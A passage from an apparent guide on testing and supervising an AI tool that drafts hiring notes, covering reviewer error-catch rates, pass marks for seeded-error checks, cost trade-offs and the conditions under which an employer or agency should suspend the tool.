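The two reviewers caught 21 of the 25 altered facts but only nine of the 25 omissions. Telling them to be more careful is unlikely to help much, because they can't tell from a draft note alone what is missing from it. They could instead list each applicant's licence, qualifications and years of relevant work before opening the draft, then check the draft against the list.

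Marsh caught 18 of her 25 errors and Reeve caught 12. The gap could easily be due to chance, so it would be wrong to rank them by it, let alone discipline Reeve. If staff believe a poor result will count against them, they will try to pass the test instead of reviewing as they usually do.

The panel authorised the notes because it assumed Marsh would correct them. It should now suspend that permission and have someone recheck the notes already in use, starting with those for applicants who could still be invited. If it wants to try the checklist again, it needs new seeded errors and a pass mark fixed in advance. The pass mark should be at least 46 of 50 errors caught, so that the panel can be reasonably sure the true catch rate is above 80%.

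One argument for keeping the tool is that Marsh makes mistakes in her own notes too. If more than two or three in every 100 of her notes are materially wrong, the corrected drafts may be better. Nobody has checked how often she makes such mistakes, but the employer could do so by comparing 100 of her old notes with the applications.

However, testing the 250 notes takes 25 hours at six minutes each, while the tool saves at most five hours in a round of hiring. Unless the employer recruits often, it would do better to let Marsh write the notes. A benefits agency that uses the same software on 50,000 claims a year cannot justify skipping the test for this reason, because 25 hours is very little time for that many claims.

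### When to suspend a use

The panel should write down in advance what will make it stop, because a team that has grown used to a tool will usually want to wait for one more month of figures. Any of these signs should be enough:

- reviewers fall below the pass mark on seeded errors;
- many cases take less time than anyone needs to read the file;
- a reviewer can't explain her decisions, or gives the same reason for case after case;
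- the supplier has changed the model, or the records don't identify the version;
- a manager has penalised or discouraged someone for overriding the output;
- fresh reviews reverse far more decisions than before;
- one group's chances have fallen since the tool arrived, and nobody can explain why;
- people ask for a human review and nobody carries it out.

Some of these could be false alarms. A group's chances may fall by coincidence in a round with only 30 invitations, and a run of reversals may reflect a stricter reviewer. Suspending the tool while someone investigates is still reasonable if people can do the work without it. Marsh can go back to writing her own notes the same afternoon. An agency that has cut its staff because software drafts its assessments can't switch back so easily, and may keep using a tool it no longer trusts. Before adopting a tool, an agency should make sure it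 will keep enough trained people to work without it.
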